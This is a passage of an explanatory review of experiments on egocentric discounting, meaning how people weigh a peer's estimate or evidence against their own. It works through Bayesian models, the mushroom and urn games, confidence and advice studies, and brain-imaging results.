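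The peers were real people who had played an earlier version of the game alone. The computer picked one of their answers that was 15 to 18 percentage points from the participant's own, on the side of the truth if possible. Because the distance hardly varied, it can't explain why people moved further in some trials than in others. Favoring answers on the side of the truth made the peers more helpful than random ones, but participants got no feedback and couldn't know this, so a fair benchmark has to leave it out.

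Online, 101 people typed their answers to 42 such trials. In a second experiment, 68 people answered 60 trials with a slider while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Both groups also saw a few peers who were much nearer or farther, which made the game more realistic, but the researchers left these trials out of the analysis. Each online participant earned £1.50, minus 4 pence for every point of error, on one estimate drawn at random.

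### Adding up the mushrooms

The model behind the experiment represents each estimate as a pile of mushrooms. A participant who has seen 5 mushrooms and estimates that 40% are blue has a pile of 2 blue and 3 red. If a peer has seen 25 and estimates 56%, his pile is 14 blue and 11 red. Because the two people looked in different fields, Bayes' rule adds the piles, which gives 16 blue out of 30, or 53%. The participant should therefore move 13 of the 16 percentage points towards the peer, a weight of 0.83. If she had seen 45 mushrooms, her pile would be 18 blue and 27 red. The combined pile would be 32 blue out of 70, or 46%, and her weight on the peer would be 0.36.

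In general, if she has seen n mushrooms and the peer has seen m, then

weight on the peer = m / (n + m)

The precision formula applies here too. If the true share of blue mushrooms is θ, the share in a random sample of n mushrooms has an error variance of θ(1 − θ)/n. Its precision is therefore proportional to n, so an estimate from 45 mushrooms is nine times as precise as one from 5.

The model also says how sure the participant should be. Her belief about the share x is a beta distribution, with a density proportional to

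x^(B − 1) × (1 − x)^(R − 1)

where B and R are the numbers of blue and red mushrooms in the combined pile, plus one of each. The extra two stand for someone who has seen nothing and thinks every share equally likely. The curve peaks exactly at the share in the combined pile and gets narrower as the pile grows.

Nobody told participants how many mushrooms the peer had seen. Hofmans and van den Bos set the number at 25, the average of 5 and 45, in their simplest model, but this slightly overrates the peer. If he is equally likely to have seen 5 or 45, the participant should average the weights she would give his estimate in the two cases. That gives 0.70 when she has seen 5 mushrooms (halfway between 0.50 and 0.90) and 0.30 when she has seen 45 (halfway between 0.10 and 0.50). These two weights average 0.50, as they should for people from the same population, while the weights that assume 25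 mushrooms, 0.83 and 0.36, average 0.60.

### How far people moved

Participants gave the peer's opinion an average weight of 0.34 online and 0.39 in the scanner. The researchers excluded 15 online participants who kept their initial estimate on more than 70% of the trials. Including them would have lowered the online average, possibly to about 0.30.

People moved further toward the peer's estimate when they had seen fewer mushrooms and when the peer was more confident, as the formula predicts. But seeing 45 mushrooms instead of 5 lowered the weight on that estimate by only 0.05 online and 0.16 in the scanner, when it should have fallen by about 0.4. The peer's confidence had a larger effect. Each step, from low to medium or from medium to high, raised the weight by 0.09 online and 0.17 in the scanner.

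Hofmans and van den Bos then inferred from each participant's behavior how many mushrooms she treated her own estimate and the peer's estimate as being based on. For her own estimate, they multiplied the number of mushrooms she had seen by a factor, using one factor for 5 mushrooms and another for 45. For the peer's estimate, they fitted a number that rose by a constant amount with each step in the peer's confidence. The table gives the median results.

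| Whose pile | Online | Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Participant who saw 5 | 140 | 145 |
| Participant who saw 45 | 180 | 270 |
| Peer with low confidence | 72 | 55 |
| Peer with medium confidence | 115 | 149 |
| Peer with high confidence | 150 | 241 |

Online, people acted as if 45 mushrooms were worth 1.3 times as much as 5, and in the scanner 1.9 times as much, instead of nine times. The average weights give nearly the same answer without the model. One minus the weight, divided by the weight, is the ratio of the participant's pile to the peer's. Online, the weights were about 0.365 after 5 mushrooms and 0.315 after 45, so the participant's pile was 1.74 times the peer's after 5 and 2.17 times after 45, a 1.25-fold increase. The same calculation gives about a twofold increase in the scanner. If 45 mushrooms had counted nine times as much as 5, the online weight would have dropped from 0.365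 to 0.06.

The ratios between the piles mean much more than their sizes, since nobody who has seen 5 mushrooms thinks she has seen 140. The model treats each final estimate as a random draw from the participant's belief curve, and a pile of 30 mushrooms gives a curve with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Many answers would then fall outside the 15 to 18 points between the two estimates. Hofmans and van den Bos dropped the trials in which this happened, so only a large pile, which makes the curve narrow, can fit the remaining answers. The size of the pile therefore partly reflects how consistently people answered.

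The ratios show where people went wrong. Suppose that peers with low, medium and high confidence had seen 5, 25 and 45 mushrooms, respectively. This is a rough guess, but participants in the scanner experiment did rate their own confidence higher in practice trials with 45 mushrooms than with 5. The table compares the weights implied by this guess with those implied by the fitted piles.

| Participant saw | Peer's confidence | Weight from the guess | Fitted, online | Fitted, scanner |
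|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 5 | Medium | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 5 | High | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 45 | Low | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 45 | Medium | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 45 | High | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

After 45 mushrooms, people gave their peers' estimates about the right weight, except that they gave unsure peers too much. After 5 mushrooms, they gave all peers too little. Most of the egocentric discounting in this game seems to come from people not realising how little they could learn from 5 mushrooms. When half the forest is blue, an estimate from 5 mushrooms has a standard deviation of about 22 points. Combining it optimally with the estimate of a peer who saw 45 would reduce this to 7, and the online weight of 0.52 reduces it to 11.

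Participants may have had a good reason to give 45 mushrooms less weight than the model does. Hofmans and van den Bos point out that 5 mushrooms are easy to remember, while the 45 went by quickly, so people may have been surer of what they had seen when they had seen less. The model leaves this out because it assumes the initial estimate exactly matches the mushrooms on the screen. If a participant misjudges the share among 45 mushrooms by about 10 points, they deserve only 3.2 times the weight of 5 that she counted correctly. With errors of about 15 points, they deserve 1.8 times the weight, which is close to the weight people gave them in the scanner. That would be a large error, though, and measuring how accurate the initial estimates were would show whether people made it.

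### A tendency to keep

The model needs one more part to fit the data, a tendency to keep the initial estimate without weighing the peer's at all. *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* had already combined Bayesian updating with such a tendency, which there depended on distance. In the mushroom game it depended on the peer's confidence. If confidence is c, with 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high, the best version of the model is

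probability of ignoring the peer = β^c

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. Someone with a β of 0.4 ignores 40% of the peers with low confidence, 16% of those with medium confidence and 6% of those with high confidence. On the other trials she adds up the piles.

Hofmans and van den Bos arrived at this version by adding one part at a time and checking whether the fit improved. They compared models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that is lower, and therefore better, when a model makes the observed answers more likely and has fewer free parameters. It does not measure whether the participants are Bayesian. The table shows the difference between each model's score and the best one.

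| Model | Parameters per person | Online | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mushroom counts, peer saw 25 | 0 | 3,199 | 4,693 |
| One factor for the participant's pile | 1 | 2,204 | 3,644 |
| Separate factors for 5 and 45 | 2 | 786 | 2,940 |
| Also a fitted pile for the peer | 3 | 745 | 2,152 |
| Peer's pile grows with his confidence | 4 | 568 | 143 |
| Also a constant tendency to keep | 5 | 232 | 246 |
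| Tendency to keep depends on own certainty | 6 | 799 | 632 |
| Tendency to keep falls as β/c | 5 | 58 | 55 |
| Tendency to keep falls as β^c | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the scanner, the fit improved most when the peer's pile grew with his confidence, which lowered the score by about 2,000. Online, adjusting the participant's own pile improved the fit most. A constant tendency to keep one's estimate improved the fit online but worsened it in the scanner. The tendency helped in both experiments only when it weakened as the peer became more confident. The improvement was modest, about 6 points per person online and 2 in the scanner. The scores for β/c and β^c differ by less than one point per person, so the exact form of the weakening remains uncertain.

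A Bayesian would never ignore a peer completely, but doing so sometimes adds little uncertainty. Suppose again that half the forest is blue and an unsure peer has seen 5 mushrooms. A participant who has seen 45 and ignores him ends up with a standard deviation of 7.5 points instead of 7.1. If she has seen only 5, ignoring him leaves her at 22 points instead of 16. It would therefore make sense to ignore him more often after seeing 45 mushrooms than after seeing 5, but the version of the model with a separate tendency to ignore the peer in each case fitted worse than the one with a single tendency.

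### Confidence outside the forest

Hofmans and van den Bos assigned both the participant's evidence and the peer's confidence. In *Own and others’ confidence in social information use*, Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026) instead measured the participant's confidence, in two larger groups of Americans. In the first experiment, 203 people saw a picture of 50 to 100 animals for six seconds and estimated how many there were. In the second, 213 people predicted how states would vote in the 2020 presidential election, which was a week away. In both experiments, participants rated their confidence, saw a real peer's estimate and confidence, and could then revise their own estimate. The average weight they gave the peer's estimate was 0.37 in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second.

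Gradassi and colleagues report how much the weight changes when either person's confidence is high instead of low. Those effects imply the following weights.

| Own confidence | Peer's confidence | Animals | Election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Low | High | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| High | Low | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| High | High | 0.38 | 0.31 |

When the two people were equally confident, the weight was almost the same whether both were sure or both unsure. This fits the precision formula, in which only the ratio of the two precisions matters. But the formula also predicts that the weight between equals is 0.5, and that the weights for "low meets high" and "high meets low" add up to one. In these experiments, the sums were 0.83 and 0.63.

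As in the mushroom game, the peer's confidence had more effect than the participant's own. With the animals, a confident peer raised the weight on the peer's estimate by 0.12 if the participant was unsure, while a participant's own confidence lowered it by only 0.05 if the peer was unsure. In the formula the two matter equally, as long as both people mean the same thing by "confident". Participants may have doubted that they did, and a peer's confidence can be a poor guide to his accuracy.

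Participants compromised in 72% of the animal trials and 60% of the election trials, kept their own estimate in 19% and 30%, and adopted the peer's in 9% and 8%. Unsure participants with a confident peer were less likely to keep their estimate and more likely to compromise or adopt the peer's, so the peer's confidence affected both whether people changed their estimates and by how much.

### When the peer says the opposite

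Every peer in these experiments disagreed with the participant, but only by some distance along a scale. A peer's confidence seems to count for less when he flatly contradicts the participant. In a scanner experiment in Virginia, people judged whether each of 175 houses was listed for more or less than a given price, and bet between 1 and 60 cents on each answer. They then saw the judgment and bet of a partner they had met beforehand, and could change their bet but not their judgment. A computer program made up the partner's answers, which agreed with the participant's half the time.

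The 31 participants included in the analysis raised their bets by 7.9 cents on average when the partner agreed and lowered them by 3.6 cents when he disagreed. The size of the partner's bet, a measure of his confidence, affected theirs only when he agreed. After allowing for their first bet, the correlation between his bet and their final bet was 0.27 after agreement and 0.05 after disagreement. They remembered his bets equally well in both cases, so they hadn't just stopped paying attention when he disagreed.

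Bayes' rule predicts a different pattern. If a participant has a 60% chance of being right and her partner is just as reliable, her chance rises to 69% when he agrees and falls to 50% when he disagrees. Disagreement should therefore matter at least as much as agreement, and a more reliable partner should move her further in both cases. If her chance drops below 50%, she should bet the minimum, and a stronger objection can't lower her bet any further. But people lowered their bets by only 3.6 cents, from an average of about 33, so they were still far above the minimum.

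The mushroom game shows that people can use the confidence of a peer who disagrees with them. The more confident he was, the more weight they gave his estimate, even though it was always at least 15 points from their own. This may be because they could compromise, whereas the people betting on houses had to keep a judgment their partner disagreed with. The researchers designed the house game to make people feel committed, and they note that an earlier study, in which people could reverse their decision, found no such bias. That study also used visual evidence instead of another person's opinion, so we can't tell which of the two differences mattered.

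The house judgments were also barely better than guessing, at 52% correct. Because neither partner knew much, agreement gave participants almost no reason to raise their bets. They may have erred more by reacting too strongly to agreement than by reacting too weakly to disagreement.

### Products and their reviews

De Martino, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2017), in *Social Information Is Integrated into Value and Confidence Judgments*, applied the same reasoning to taste. Participants rated how much they liked 210 Amazon products and how confident they were in each rating. Later, in a scanner, they saw each product with its average customer rating, the number of reviews and how the reviews were spread from one to five stars, and rated it again. The analysis covered 18 people.

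Participants' ratings moved towards the customers' average. The ratings moved more when participants had been less confident and when the product had more reviews, as a Bayesian's would if she took the reviews as evidence about how much she would like the product. Participants also became less confident when their first rating had been far from the average.

Part of this shift would happen without any social influence. If someone gives a product an unusually low rating by chance, her second rating will probably be higher, closer to the customers' average. Ratings she is unsure of probably vary more by chance, so they should drift more. Participants couldn't see their first rating when they gave the second, which leaves more room for drift. A group who rated everything twice without seeing reviews would show how large this drift is. The effect of the number of reviews is better evidence of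 social influence, because chance errors in a participant's own ratings should not depend on that number.

The incentives were also unlike those in an estimation task. Participants would receive one of the products, and rating a product higher improved their chances of getting it. There was no correct answer, so the experiment can show whether people treat reviews as evidence, but not whether they give reviews too little weight.

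### What the scanner adds

Both teams used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Hofmans and van den Bos had usable scans from 58 people. Parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead, were more active when participants had seen only 5 mushrooms, and nearby, partly overlapping parts were more active when the peer was confident. The response to seeing only 5 mushrooms came before the peer's estimate appeared. Hofmans and van den Bos suggest that the region prepares for new information and then combines it with what the person already believes.

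They also looked for brain activity that tracked how much each belief changed. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole belief curve before and after the peer's estimate, so the same shift counts as a larger change when the curves are narrow. The divergence was related to activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex. But they calculated it from the fitted piles, so it varies with the participant's certainty and the peer's confidence. When they put all three into one analysis, the peer's confidence still explained activity in these areas and the divergence did not.

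De Martino and colleagues also found that activity in a higher part of the medial prefrontal cortex rose with the divergence. That part responded more strongly in people whom the reviews influenced less, perhaps because it registers disagreement with the group. In the house game, activity in a region further back tracked the size of the partner's bet when he agreed but not when he disagreed, which matched people's behavior.

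These scans help locate where the brain handles confidence, but they give little evidence on whether people follow Bayes' rule. Hofmans and van den Bos got similar maps when they replaced the fitted piles with the plain experimental conditions (5 or 45 mushrooms and low, medium or high confidence). Any theory in which people pay attention to both their own uncertainty and the peer's confidence would predict this kind of activity, including one that uses no probabilities at all. The connection between the areas that responded to the participant's uncertainty and those that responded to the peer's confidence did not get stronger when people changed their beliefs more.

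### Can a flexible model fail?

The mushroom game can test Bayes' rule because the experimenters know how many mushrooms each participant saw. The Bayesian model that uses these real counts has no free parameters, and it did by far the worst of the ten models that Hofmans and van den Bos compared. It also assumes that the peer saw 25 mushrooms, but no other number would make it fit well, because people treated seeing 45 mushrooms as at most twice as informative as seeing 5, whatever they thought of the peer.

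The winning model has five parameters per person, so it could have fitted very different behaviour. If people had revised their estimates more after seeing 45 mushrooms than after 5, the fitted factors would have given the larger sample less weight, and people would still have counted as Bayesian under the model, with unusual beliefs about mushrooms. The evidence that people respond to their own uncertainty in the right direction therefore comes from the average weights rather than the model's good fit.

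The model still has to fit six average weights, one for each combination of own certainty and peer confidence, with only four parameters, the three ratios between the piles and the tendency to keep. That leaves two ways for it to be wrong about the weights. In particular, when people do add up the piles, a change in the peer's confidence has to multiply the odds w/(1 − w) by the same factor whether the participant saw 5 mushrooms or 45. The model also has to predict how often people keep their estimate. The model of product reviews is much harder to prove wrong, because it gives each participant 215 parameters for 420 ratings, one for her true liking of each product and five others. De Martino and colleagues did test it on data they hadn't used to fit it, the second confidence ratings, and found an average correlation of 0.18 with the precision the model assigned.

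Hofmans and van den Bos acknowledge that they compared only Bayesian models, so a non-Bayesian model might fit better than their best one. They suggest testing other kinds, such as models in which evidence builds up over time until the person decides. A simpler alternative would start with a typical weight on the peer's estimate, raise it a little when the participant is unsure and a little more when the peer is confident, and include the same tendency to keep one's own estimate. It would need about as many parameters and would not involve counting.

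Moving further when unsure is weaker evidence for Bayesian updating than it seems, because people also do it when their certainty should make no difference under Bayes' rule. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) showed 118 participants a grid of 100 black and white squares, either for a quarter of a second or for up to 30 seconds. The computer then picked a square at random, and participants stated the probability that it was white. They then saw the result of a test of the square's colour, which they knew was right 60% or 80% of the time, and stated the probability again.

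Suppose someone thinks that 70% of the squares are white, and a test with 80% accuracy indicates that a randomly chosen square is white. She should raise her estimate of the chance that this square is white from 70% to 90%, however sure she is that 70% of the squares are white. For example, if she thinks it equally likely that 50% or 90% of the squares are white, the chance is still 70% before the test and 90% after it.

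Yet participants moved less when they had time to count. Their revisions fell short of what Bayes' rule required, given their own first answers, by about 8 points after the quick look and 12 after the long one. All of them did the quick version first, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the difference. But 82% agreed afterwards that the more confident they were about the squares, the less they should respond to the test. They seem to follow a general rule of holding on to what they are sure of. That rule is correct in the mushroom game, where it would make people look partly Bayesian even if they never weighed one sample against another.

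## The urn experiments: equal evidence from oneself and from others

Participants in the mushroom game didn't know how many mushrooms their peer had seen, so those who gave his estimate little weight may have assumed that he had seen few. A low weight proves an error only if the participant knows that the peer's evidence is as good as her own. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) reviewed five kinds of experiment and counted 45 studies in which people made too little use of information from others and four in which they made too much. But a participant who sees only another person's guess has to consider how well he reasoned. *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2020) reports that people value private information above social information partly because they think that others don't follow Bayes' rule. That would be a reason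 to distrust someone's guess, but not the evidence he saw.

Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, therefore gave participants the other person's evidence itself. An urn held 20 balls, and the number of red ones was equally likely to be anything from 4 to 16. Two strangers each drew 1, 5 or 9 balls from the same urn, putting each ball back before drawing the next, and then privately guessed how many were red. Drawing takes no skill, so each ball was equally good evidence whoever drew it.

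Suppose a participant draws 3 red balls and 2 white ones, and her partner draws 4 red and 1 white. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the urn holds s red balls is proportional to

(s/20)⁷ × (1 − s/20)³

because 7 of the ten balls were red. Participants lose a fixed sum for every ball by which they miss, and the guess with the highest expected payment is 13. It would be 11 if she had only her own five draws. If she had drawn all ten balls herself, it would still be 13, which gives the experimenters a simple test. They fitted

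guess = c + a × (own red − own white) + b × (partner's red − partner's white)

and checked whether a and b are equal. A Bayesian's guess would rise by about 0.72 for each additional red ball, whoever drew it.

### Discussing, hearing and watching

The first experiment took place in Chennai, India, with 500 people who had an average of eight years of schooling. In one round, each participant drew both sets of balls herself. In another, her partner drew the second set, and she could learn about it only by talking to him. In a third, the experimenter told her exactly what he had drawn. She guessed, talked with him, and then guessed again. Both partners received the same payment for one randomly chosen guess, so neither could gain by misleading the other.

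The second experiment, with 292 people in Chennai, varied how participants received the information. In the most extreme version, the two partners sat side by side and watched each other draw. The third experiment was online, with 4,489 people in the United States and Britain, and the computer randomly chose whether each person saw her own draws or her partner's first. The table shows how many balls participants added to their guess for each additional red ball.

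| Experiment | How participants learned the partner's draws | Own ball | Partner's ball | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discussion | 0.52 | 0.24 | 54% |
| 1 | Experimenter reported them | 0.52 | 0.07 | 86% |
| 1 | Experimenter reported them, then discussion | 0.52 | 0.28 | 46% |
| 2 | Discussion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 87% |
| 2 | Experimenter reported them | 0.59 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 2 | Reported one ball at a time | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% (not significant) |
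| 2 | Reported, with no earlier guess | 0.58 | 0.34 | 43% (not significant) |
| 2 | Reported before own draws | 0.74 | 0.34 | 53% |
| 2 | Watched the partner draw | 0.63 | 0.37 | 41% |
| 3 | Written summary | 0.52 | 0.43 | 17% |
| 3 | Animation of each draw | 0.53 | 0.42 | 19% |
| 3 | Animation, and no clicking for own draws | 0.48 | 0.46 | 4% (not significant) |

For the first experiment, the "own ball" column uses the second set of balls from the round in which one person drew both sets. This is the fairest comparison because people gave more weight to whatever they learned last, and the partner's balls always came last.

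People who watched their partner draw balls from the urn gave the partner's draws a weight of 0.37 out of a total of 1.00. By coincidence, this is also the average weight people give an unknown peer's estimate in ordinary tasks. In the online version, the partner's share was about 0.45, close to the correct share of 0.50.

Discounting their partners' draws reduced participants' earnings. In the first experiment, each additional ball that participants drew themselves raised their expected earnings by 3.31 rupees, while each additional ball the partner drew raised them by only 0.57 rupees when the two could talk.

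### What the urn rules out

Distrust can't be the main cause, because a participant who sees a ball come out of the urn doesn't have to believe anyone. Doubts about the partner's competence can't be the main cause either. In a separate round, the experimenter reported the partner's guess instead of his draws. This gave participants a reason to doubt his reasoning, but they discounted the guess by 85%, almost exactly as much as the draws.

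Confusion about the task is unlikely to explain the gap, because it would affect how participants used their own and their partner's draws alike. Participants also answered about 80% of the comprehension questions correctly on the first attempt and used their own second set of draws sensibly. Conlon and colleagues raised the payments by half in the second experiment and doubled them in the third, with no significant effect on the gap. The gap also remained when they told some online participants that their partner would not be guessing, in case people were trying to beat their partner.

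The evidence against memory as the explanation is weaker. In a surprise question after the last online round, 60% of participants remembered their own draws and 55% remembered their partner's. Those who remembered both sets perfectly still responded 9% less to their partner's draws, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.06). A proper test would make one set harder to remember, which these experiments did not do.

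Most participants did not know they were discounting their partner's evidence. Online, 77% said they had treated the two sets of balls the same, yet this group responded 15% less to their partner's balls than to their own.

The gap almost disappeared in the condition shown in the last row of the table, which is the best clue to its cause. Participants in that condition didn't click to draw their own balls. The computer played the same animation for both sets and labelled each ball as the participant's or her partner's. Conlon and colleagues conclude that acting to get information makes it more prominent in a person's mind. The label may also have some effect of its own, because a second analysis, which fits an exponent to each set of draws in Bayes' rule, still finds a significant gap in that condition. Clicking also can't explain why the gap was so much larger in Chennai than online. Drawing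 real balls beside a real stranger may have widened it, or the two groups of people may differ in some other way.

### Swapping people's answers

Yaniv attributes egocentric discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own opinions but not for other people's. In the urn game, however, the partner's opinion was based on the balls he drew, and participants knew all of them.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested the same explanation with American participants, who estimated life expectancy in eight countries. The participants then saw each of their answers beside one from "another participant" and could revise their own. For one or two countries, the answer attributed to the other participant was actually the one they had given themselves.

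In the first of the four experiments, the experimenters made up the number that the screen showed as the participant's own answer. In the other three, the screen showed her answer about a different country. Suppose she had answered 80 for one country and 68 for another. When the first country came up again, the screen showed 68 as her answer and 80 as the other participant's. If people follow the reasons behind their estimates, she should move more than halfway from 68 to 80, which means giving the supposed peer a weight above 0.5.

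| Experiment | Unaware participants | Weight on the peer, ordinary questions | Weight on the "peer", swapped questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: invented "own" answer | 76 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2: answers to two questions exchanged | 84 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3: as in 2, each number lowered by 1 | 33 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4: exchanged, with instructions to answer quickly | 37 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Participants always favoured the number they believed was theirs. In the second experiment, they gave their real answer a weight of 0.80 when the screen presented it as theirs and 0.26 when it didn't.

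Trouche and colleagues also considered a less rational version of the account, in which people invent reasons afterwards for whatever answer they think they gave. Hurrying people should then reduce discounting, because they have less time to invent reasons. It didn't, but hurrying only cut the average response time from 6.3 to 5.4 seconds, which is probably still long enough to invent a reason. Participants who took longer were no more attached to the answers they thought they had given than the rest.

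The swap is strong evidence against the idea that people remember good reasons for their answers, but it has a weakness. The analysis includes only people who said afterwards that they had not noticed anything, between 68% and 84% of each group. Someone with a real reason for her answer is more likely to notice a change to it, so the people who remained may be those who had guessed. However, most of those who claimed to have noticed could not say which country the swap involved.

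Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Harvey and Harries, who showed people opinions labelled as their own or someone else's, sometimes falsely. People gave an opinion extra weight if they had produced it or had only been told they had. The label alone did little in the online urn game, but the two results may be compatible, because people who read "your answer" under a number believe they worked it out, while those who see "your marble" appear on a screen know they did nothing to produce it.

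### Judging without an opinion

If attachment to one's own opinion distorts the weights, people who have no opinion should weigh others' estimates better. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, had students estimate the calories in 20 foods with the help of estimates drawn at random from a pool of 100. One group knew which food each question was about. The "blindfolded" group was given only a label, such as food "D" or "K", so it could only combine the numbers.

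In the first study, students who knew the food estimated its calories and then saw five other estimates. The blindfolded students, who did not know the food, saw six estimates. Students who knew the food kept their own estimate 52.5% of the time, while blindfolded students chose the first estimate in their list only 12.3% of the time. The average error was 76 calories for students who knew the food, 66 for blindfolded students, and 55 for a plain average of the six estimates. With six estimates available, the students who knew the food were about as accurate as an average of two.

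In the second study nobody had to state an initial estimate, and the errors were almost the same as before, 76 for people who knew the food and 66 for those who didn't. Knowing the food was therefore enough to make people less accurate. In the third study, blindfolded students gave an estimate from five opinions and then learned what the food was. They changed their answer about 80% of the time, but their error only rose from 64 to 66, compared with 78 for students who had known the food from the start. Their confidence rose from 44% to 60%, although they were no more accurate.

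More information can't make a Bayesian's estimates worse on average, so the students who knew the food were making a mistake. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel attribute the mistake to access to reasons. Someone who knows the food finds some estimates more plausible than others and leans towards those. Trouche and colleagues' results count against this explanation, but the finding doesn't depend on it.

The urn data suggest that people discount a partner's evidence even when they have no estimate of their own to defend. Half of the online participants saw their partner's balls before drawing any themselves. Their first guesses responded 17% less to those balls than other participants' first guesses did to balls they had drawn themselves. The difference was 10% when both sets were shown as animations. These gaps are small compared with those in Chennai, so already having an opinion may well add to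 the discounting.

### Confidence and trust

Another explanation is that people update correctly from wrong beliefs. They overestimate their own accuracy or underestimate the peer's, then apply the precision formula to those estimates. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, asked Chinese participants to count coins in photographs of a glass, and measured their confidence and their trust in the adviser with questionnaires running from 0 to 6.

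In their first study, 50 people gave the adviser an average weight of 0.24. Confidence averaged 3.4 and trust 2.2, and together they explained half of the variation in weight between people. A one-point rise in trust was associated with a weight 0.08 higher, and a one-point rise in confidence with a weight 0.07 lower.

The next two studies each changed one factor. Blurring the photographs for some of 94 participants lowered their confidence from 3.5 to 3.0, left trust the same, and raised the weight from 0.36 to 0.45. In the last study, 104 participants got estimates from an adviser who was either trained or untrained in the task. Trust was 3.9 for the trained adviser and 1.8 for the untrained one, and the weights were 0.51 and 0.20.

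Both factors clearly matter, as the formula predicts. But Wang and Du measured trust after the final estimate, so some participants may have rated the adviser poorly because they had just ignored him. The result for the untrained adviser is also hard to justify on Bayesian grounds. Participants heard that his accuracy was average, which would make him as accurate as a typical participant, so his opinion should get a weight of 0.5.

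Wrong beliefs also don't fully explain why people discount advice. Soll and Mannes found that some discounting remained after they accounted for people's tendency to overrate themselves. In the experiments with artificial advisers, described later, people discount advice even when an experimenter has told them how accurate they and the adviser are. The urn game also involves no personal ability that people could overrate.

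### Is caution a good habit?

The peer estimates in these experiments are honest. Outside the laboratory, others may lie or not try very hard, so people who formed their habits there might be right to be careful. Trouche and colleagues take this view and suggest that people have an evolved tendency to discount what others tell them, which trust or good arguments can override.

Jaquiery's *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* simulates how such a habit could spread. Each of 1,000 agents makes 60 estimates, combining its own with another agent's by a fixed weight. Agents with smaller errors are more likely to have offspring, which inherit the weight, occasionally with a small change. The simulation runs for 100 generations. Because the agents are equally good on average, the best weight on the peer is 0.5 when advice is honest.

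Discounting evolved in three situations:

- Advisers occasionally give an answer far off on the wrong side of the truth. When they did so 0.6 to 0.9% of the time, the weight on the peer fell to between 0.2 and 0.3, as low as in many experiments.
- Advice is noisier than the agent's own estimate. About 30% extra noise had the same effect.
- Everyone is honest and equally able, but half the agents express their confidence more strongly than the others do, so agents misread each other.

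The direction of these results makes sense, but their size is puzzling. If the misleading answers are as far off as Jaquiery describes, sending them 0.75% of the time raises the mean squared error of advice by about a tenth, which lowers the best weight under the precision formula only from 0.5 to 0.48. The best weight would be 0.37 if one answer in twenty were misleading, and 0.25 if about one in seven were. It isn't absurd to suspect strangers of misleading that often, but the simulation implies much less suspicion.

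Jaquiery then tested whether people adjust to the risk of deception. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, participants dated historical events on a timeline with help from two advisers. They read that the first would give the best advice he could and that the second "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer". The computer generated both advisers' answers in the same way. Jaquiery compared the weights participants gave to advice they rated as honest. Two of the 17 people in the analysis never rated the second adviser's advice as honest, so the comparison left them out. The other 15 gave the first adviser a weight of 0.67 and the second 0.48. In a larger experiment, people met a different adviser on every question, from either a helpful or a suspect group. The same comparison, with 43 people, gave weights of 0.55 for the helpful group and 0.44 for the suspect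 group.

People can evidently become more cautious about advice. As Jaquiery acknowledges, these experiments don't show that people are cautious by default, since participants gave the helpful adviser a high weight, though it was still too low. In the smaller experiment, participants' initial errors averaged 19 years and the advisers' about 8, for which the precision formula gives a weight of about 0.85. Two further experiments looked for an effect of misread confidence by letting people get used to how an adviser expressed confidence, and found no support for one.

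In Watson and Morgan's *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, the deceptive advice came from real participants. Two players answered the same questions in turn, and the second could revise after receiving advice from the first. When the incentives were competitive, more players gave dishonest advice, and advice had less influence.

In a 2011 online discussion of *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel proposed testing the defence by promising advisers a bonus that depends on how well the participant does and seeing whether the discounting goes away. Hugo Mercier, later one of Trouche's co-authors, replied that this might not settle the matter, because human minds may not be equipped for the rare case of perfectly shared interests. Conlon and colleagues in effect ran the test in Chennai, where partners shared the payment equally, and people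 still discounted heavily.

Mercier's reply defends the theory but makes it harder to refute. He did suggest a better test, among close relatives, who have less reason to deceive one another. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in the Household*, played the urn game with married couples. Wives treated their husbands' draws like their own. Husbands responded less than half as much to their wives' draws as to their own, even when they knew exactly what those draws were. Among strangers, both men and women discounted the other person's draws. If the cause were caution about other people's motives, it is hard to see why husbands would show it toward their spouses when wives did not. The online condition without clicking is also a problem for the theory, because participants barely discounted a marble that belonged to somebody else.

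### Evidence and hearsay

One good reason to give several peers less weight than the same number of independent observations is that the peers may have got their views from each other. Fränken, Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Belief revision in a micro-social network*, tested whether people allow for this. Participants imagined advising a party on which of two candidates to support. They saw the results of a few tests of the candidates, then set one slider for their belief and another for their certainty. Next they saw the slider settings of three local voters, two strongly in favour of one candidate and one neutral. The voters had either formed their views independently, heard from one another in sequence, or attended the same meeting.

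The 74 people in the analysis changed their beliefs less when the locals' views depended on each other, as a Bayesian would. But they did not distinguish between the two kinds of dependence. They should have changed their beliefs least when the locals formed their views in sequence, because the last local had already taken the others' views into account and was nearly neutral. In that case a Bayesian would have ended at 53% for the favoured candidate, but participants ended at 65%.

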